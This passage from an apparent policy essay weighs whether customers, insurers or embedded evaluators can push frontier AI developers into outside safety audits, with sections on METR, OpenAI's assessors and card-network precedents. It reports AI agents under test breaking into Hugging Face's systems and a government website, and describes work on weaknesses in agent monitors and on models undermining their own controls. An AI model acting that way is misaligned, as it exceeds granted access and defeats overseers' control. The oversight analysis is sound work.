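SOC 2 reports come in two types. In a Type 1 report, the accountant says whether the controls were suitably designed on a given date. In a Type 2 report, the accountant also says whether they worked over a period, often six months or a year. The company being audited chooses which systems either type covers, as it does for the two ISO certificates.

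None of the three includes a test of what a model can do. The assessors check whether the company has procedures and follows them. They don't try to get instructions for a weapon out of the model, or see whether it would copy itself out of a test environment. ISO/IEC 42001 comes closest, because the company has to consider how its AI systems could harm people, but the company does that assessment itself and decides what risk is acceptable. A developer with good security and complete records could hold all three and still sell a model that writes working attack code.

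Brundage and colleagues point to the cloud industry, where standard audit reports helped customers trust companies that they couldn't inspect. One report satisfied thousands of customers, so they didn't have to split the cost or send in separate teams. This is a good precedent for how audits of frontier AI companies could spread. But customers asked cloud companies about security because a leak would expose their own data, and most of them have much less to lose if a stranger uses the same AI model to plan an attack.

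### What an audit is worth to a customer

Tomei and colleagues give a formula for how a company values a risky AI project:

RAV = E(X) − λ·σ(X)

RAV is the risk-adjusted value. E(X) is the return the company expects on average, σ(X) is the standard deviation, which measures how much the return could vary, and λ is how much the company dislikes that variation.

Suppose a bank expects $10 million from a project, with a standard deviation of $8 million, and its risk aversion, λ, is 0.5. The project is then worth $6 million to the bank. If an audit of the model reduced the standard deviation to $6 million, the project would be worth $7 million, so the bank should be willing to pay up to $1 million for the audit. Tomei and colleagues think companies dislike risk less when a technology is fashionable. If that lowered the bank's λ to 0.1, the same audit would be worth only $200,000.

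The formula, like the first section's example, leaves out harm to outsiders, and Tomei and colleagues acknowledge that E(X) is only the company's private return. Most of the bank's uncertainty is about whether the model will make mistakes in loan documents. The part of an audit that covers unintended behaviour might reduce that uncertainty, but tests of the model's knowledge of biology wouldn't.

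The auditor's fee is probably not the main obstacle. If the nearly 12,000 organisations that spend at least $100,000 a year on Claude split the cost of a $1 million audit, each would pay about $83. Even an AAL-3 audit would cost Anthropic less than it earns in an hour. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that developers and evaluators argue about secrets, because information that shows how risky a model is can also be valuable to a competitor.

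Those fears have some basis. METR disclosed in August 2026 that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models earlier in the year and had later probed its systems. It believes they got nothing sensitive. An auditor who knows several developers' secrets would be an obvious target, and customers can't remove this risk by helping to pay for the audit. In the first section's example, where an audit costs the provider 10, the 10 is probably better understood as mostly disclosure, staff time and the chance of an embarrassing result.

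### Insurers

Insurers look better placed than customers to demand audits because they pay when things go wrong. Tomei and colleagues describe how insurers raised prices for commercial buildings exposed to natural disasters, and some owners installed new roofs and made other improvements to lower their premiums. They also think cyber insurance has encouraged companies to improve their security, since insurers charge more to companies with poor security or refuse to cover them.

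Brundage and colleagues describe two kinds of AI insurance that audits could support. Developers could insure against harm their models cause, and insurers would need audits to set the price. Businesses that use the models could also buy insurance, and insurers could offer them better terms for choosing audited models. They cite a standard that the AI Underwriting Company has proposed for the second kind.

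By January 2026 some insurers had started to exclude harm from AI from their policies, while others were selling special AI cover. An exclusion removes the insurer's reason to check the model and leaves the customer with the risk, so a customer that notices the exclusion has more reason to check. In many places insurers need a regulator's approval to add an exclusion. Brundage and colleagues want governments to settle these requests quickly, because a company that doesn't know whether it has cover won't buy more or press its supplier for an audit. They also want governments to buy only from frontier developers with explicit cover for AI risks.

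A deeper difficulty for insurers is that thousands of companies use the same few models, so one flaw could cause many losses at once. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 companies, each with a 1% chance a year of losing $1 million because of an AI failure. If the failures are unrelated, the insurer pays about $10 million a year and hardly ever more than $20 million. But if all the companies use one model and a single flaw causes the failures, the insurer has a 1% chance each year of paying $1 billion and otherwise pays nothing. Its average yearly payout is the same, but a $1 billion loss could bankrupt it.

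That insurer has a much better reason than any of the 1,000 companies to want the model audited, but it also has a good reason to stop offering the cover, which is simpler. Its influence on the provider is also indirect. A company might spend $1 million a year on a model and $50,000 on AI insurance. If the insurer takes 20% off the premium for an audited model, the company saves $10,000, or 1% of what it pays the provider. Few companies would change models for that. Refusing to insure them would be a stronger threat, but only to companies that can't do business without the cover.

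Brundage and colleagues expect insurance to work mainly for the ordinary risks of using AI. They think it suits the development of new frontier models less well, because nobody can estimate those risks from past claims.

### After the Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts models and data for AI developers. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes a wave of similar admissions afterwards, including one of hacking an Australian government website. An audit of ChatGPT alone would not have covered the agents in OpenAI's tests. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to look at a whole company partly for this reason.

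The available figures don't show large customers punishing providers for poor safety, although any such reaction should have been visible by the autumn. Anthropic's revenue rose by nearly half between the second and third quarters, even though many of its customers could have cut their spending at any time, so the news doesn't seem to have put companies off frontier models in general.

This is fairly weak evidence about OpenAI, where the best-known incident happened. Some of Anthropic's growth may even have come from companies leaving OpenAI, and a provider can grow fast while losing many customers. Business customers on yearly contracts also couldn't leave before renewal.

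The announcements of OpenAI's half-price offer to American governments and its December agreement with SpaceX don't mention an outside safety audit, although the contracts could require one. When companies such as Nvidia and Palantir restricted their employees' use of advanced models, the reported reason was privacy.

Hugging Face suffered the damage, but it had no large contract with OpenAI that it could threaten to cancel. It has since begun talks to become one of Anthropic's outside evaluators, according to Reuters. Public authorities reacted more visibly than customers did. California sued OpenAI in November, and its attorney general, Rob Bonta, said the break-in was one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control.

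### METR's access to Anthropic

On 15 October 2026 Anthropic announced that it had given six METR employees company computers, office space and access to internal tools comparable to that of its own risk-assessment teams. Anthropic's staff may talk to them as they would to a colleague working on the same problems, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026), an Argentine news report that quotes Anthropic's announcement. The METR employees cannot access customer data, legally privileged information or the design of Anthropic's models.

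Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes about the company's risks, incidents and practices. It can require METR to remove information in a few categories defined in advance, and METR can then say publicly whether it thinks the removal was justified. Earlier in the week of the announcement, Reuters had reported that Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what outside reviewers published. The day before the announcement, METR had publicly proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff and timely publication.

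Anthropic gives evaluators three tiers of access. In the lowest, they make narrow reviews and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is in this tier for now, reviewing the coverage of chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Evaluators in the middle tier get more information and can publish without approval. METR is the only organisation in the highest tier.

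METR's arrangement is closest to AAL-2 on Brundage and colleagues' scale. It has some features of AAL-3, such as close contact with staff over time, but at AAL-3 there would be more than one auditor, and they could examine any area of concern.

Anthropic compared the arrangement to bank supervision, in which regulators place examiners inside the largest banks. Unlike a bank, which can't choose its examiners or ask them to leave, Anthropic chose METR and could presumably end the arrangement. Experts quoted by Reuters raised the same worry about independence. Anthropic's own criteria for evaluators include financial and operational independence from the developer, expertise, enough access and freedom to publish.

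METR is unusually independent, financially, of the frontier developers it evaluates. It says it accepts no payment for this work, although developers give it access to their models and let it use them for free. It reported in August that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months. The best-known outside checks on frontier developers therefore depend on METR's funders and the developers' cooperation, rather than on direct payment from the developers' customers.

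Outside testing has been useful. In March, after three weeks of trying, a METR employee found several previously unknown weaknesses in the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents. METR and Redwood Research, another safety group, did the same at OpenAI in October. Reviews of written reports are more limited. In May, METR reviewed Anthropic's February risk report in *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D"*. METR noted that the report relied substantially on evidence Anthropic had not published, and that it had not examined whether Anthropic was right to leave this evidence out.

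Outside safety assessments also have gaps. *Review of the CB risk determination*, an article about Claude Mythos 5.1, broadly agrees with Anthropic's conclusion on chemical and biological risk. But it notes that Anthropic had disclosed no outside assessment of the non-public evidence behind that conclusion, and recommends one for every major release. Anthropic sold the previous version, Mythos 5, only to approved partners, so the customers with the most reason to ask for such an assessment are ones Anthropic selected.

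Customers could still help keep these arrangements going. A bank, for example, could ask Anthropic to promise that an outside evaluator will have METR's level of access and the right to publish for as long as the contract lasts. Anthropic already has such an evaluator, so the promise would require almost nothing new of it today, and the bank could win this clause much more easily than one that created an audit. The clause would also make the access harder to withdraw after an unfavourable report.

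### The White House accord and OpenAI's assessors

On 29 September, two weeks before the METR announcement, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as voluntary. The companies promised to monitor their models during training and use, keep an internal team that checks the monitoring, work with an independent external auditor or evaluator, and have a board committee oversee all this.

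Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) puts the accord at one page. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that it does not create a common auditor or a single method of testing. A company could therefore satisfy it with a few weeks of narrow testing by an evaluator of its choice. The signatories agreed to meet regularly to work out standards, and they accepted that it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations", according to the text in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026).

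The government did not use its purchasing to get this promise. The General Services Administration had issued its clause for AI contracts one day earlier, and the clause does not require a frontier audit. If the agency had copied the accord's third layer into the clause, any signatory that sold models directly to federal agencies would have been contractually required to keep the promise.

OpenAI followed on 16 November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as its assessors. Depending on the task, they can get access to unreleased models, source code, training data and monitoring records. METR will examine OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's alignment tests. Goodfire will publish its findings, but its work is closer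 to expert help than to an audit because its main audience is OpenAI's researchers.

The most detailed terms come from Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Six Apollo staff will work inside OpenAI for four months to study whether models try to undermine the controls on themselves or their successors. They will look at whether training rewards this behaviour, whether tests can provoke it, whether it happens when OpenAI's own staff use the models, and whether anyone reading a model's reasoning would notice it. Apollo can explain publicly what limited its work. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but cannot ask it to remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable.

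In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised outside evaluators "employee-like access". Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety group Nightingale, said in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that the programme falls well short of this. She added that the assessors can't read OpenAI's internal messages and that only two of the four groups seem able to talk to employees. If an employee OpenAI hasn't approved in advance approaches Apollo, Apollo must tell OpenAI before discussing anything of substance. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such assessments, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

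The blogger thezvi wrote in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that "no one was forcing OpenAI to do anything", while ITPro thought political pressure had forced it to act. Both are partly right. No law required the programme, but OpenAI tied it to the accord, and Altman had made his promise in September in response to a similar one by Anthropic. The break-in, the risk of regulation and competition between the two companies explain the timing well enough without any demand from customers.

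Customers may have had an indirect influence. The accord mentions building trust "with customers and the public", and a provider may commission an audit because it expects many small customers to value it. OpenAI and Anthropic were also preparing or completing public share offerings, and investors care about scandals. These motives are hard to separate from outside. But a company responding mainly to its customers would probably have told them which of its products the assessors would examine, and OpenAI's first assessments are mostly about models in training and internal use, which is arguably better for people who aren't its customers.

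### Food retailers and card networks

Large buyers in other industries have successfully required outside checks. In 2008 Walmart announced that suppliers of its own-brand food and some fresh food would need a certificate under a standard recognised by the Global Food Safety Initiative, which large retailers helped set up in 2000. The supplier chooses and pays an approved certifier, which inspects the factory. One certificate is supposed to satisfy every retailer, so that suppliers don't need a separate inspection for each.

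The people who ate contaminated food suffered most, but retailers also lost. Walmart's name was on the package, and a recall meant empty shelves, refunds and lawsuits. Retailers could also buy elsewhere, so a frozen vegetable supplier that refused to be certified could lose its biggest customer to a rival.

Suppliers got certified in large numbers, but it is hard to say how much illness this prevented, partly because President Obama signed a stricter food-safety law in January 2011. Some ordinary private audits of the same period failed badly. In 2008, an auditor paid by the Peanut Corporation of America rated its Georgia plant "superior". Salmonella from the company's products then made more than 700 people ill, and investigators linked it to nine deaths. Kellogg had relied on the auditor's reports and lost at least $65 million in the recall. Nestlé had sent its own inspectors to the company's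 plants and refused to buy from it.

The auditor in that case depended on the company it was inspecting, the relationship Brundage and colleagues most want to avoid in AI. They also draw a lesson from the Chinese milk scandal of 2008, after which shoppers distrusted other producers too for years. AI customers did not react that way to the Hugging Face break-in, probably because it did not hurt them.

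Payment cards are closer to AI in that a few companies control access to something nearly everyone needs. In 2004, Visa, Mastercard and other networks agreed on a common security standard for businesses that handle card numbers. Large merchants must have a yearly assessment, and small ones usually fill in a questionnaire. A merchant that refuses to comply risks fines and eventually losing the right to take cards. The networks enforce the rules through the merchant's bank, which passes the cost on to the merchant.

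The networks had good reason to act together, because card theft cost their own members and clients money. When thieves steal card numbers from a shop, the banks that issued the cards have to refund customers and replace the cards. Under the networks' rules, the banks can recover part of the loss from the merchant's side. Compliance rose quickly once Visa began pressing for it, and Visa reported at the end of 2007 that more than three quarters of its largest American merchants had met the standard.

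Passing a card-security assessment did not guarantee that a merchant would stay secure. The retailer Target passed in September 2013, and two months later thieves began stealing about 40 million card numbers from it. Target eventually agreed to pay card issuers roughly $100 million. The prospect of such payments is part of why the system works, because it gives merchants a reason to stay secure after the assessor has left.

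Amazon, Microsoft and Google are the closest equivalent in AI to the card networks, since they could require an audit of every frontier model they resell. Their fees, their shares in AI developers and competition law discourage them from doing so. They also have less reason to act than the card networks had, because none of them has to compensate a hospital when someone uses Claude to attack it. They would have more reason to require audits if courts or legislators made them pay for part of the damage, as a merchant's bank may have to when the merchant loses card numbers.
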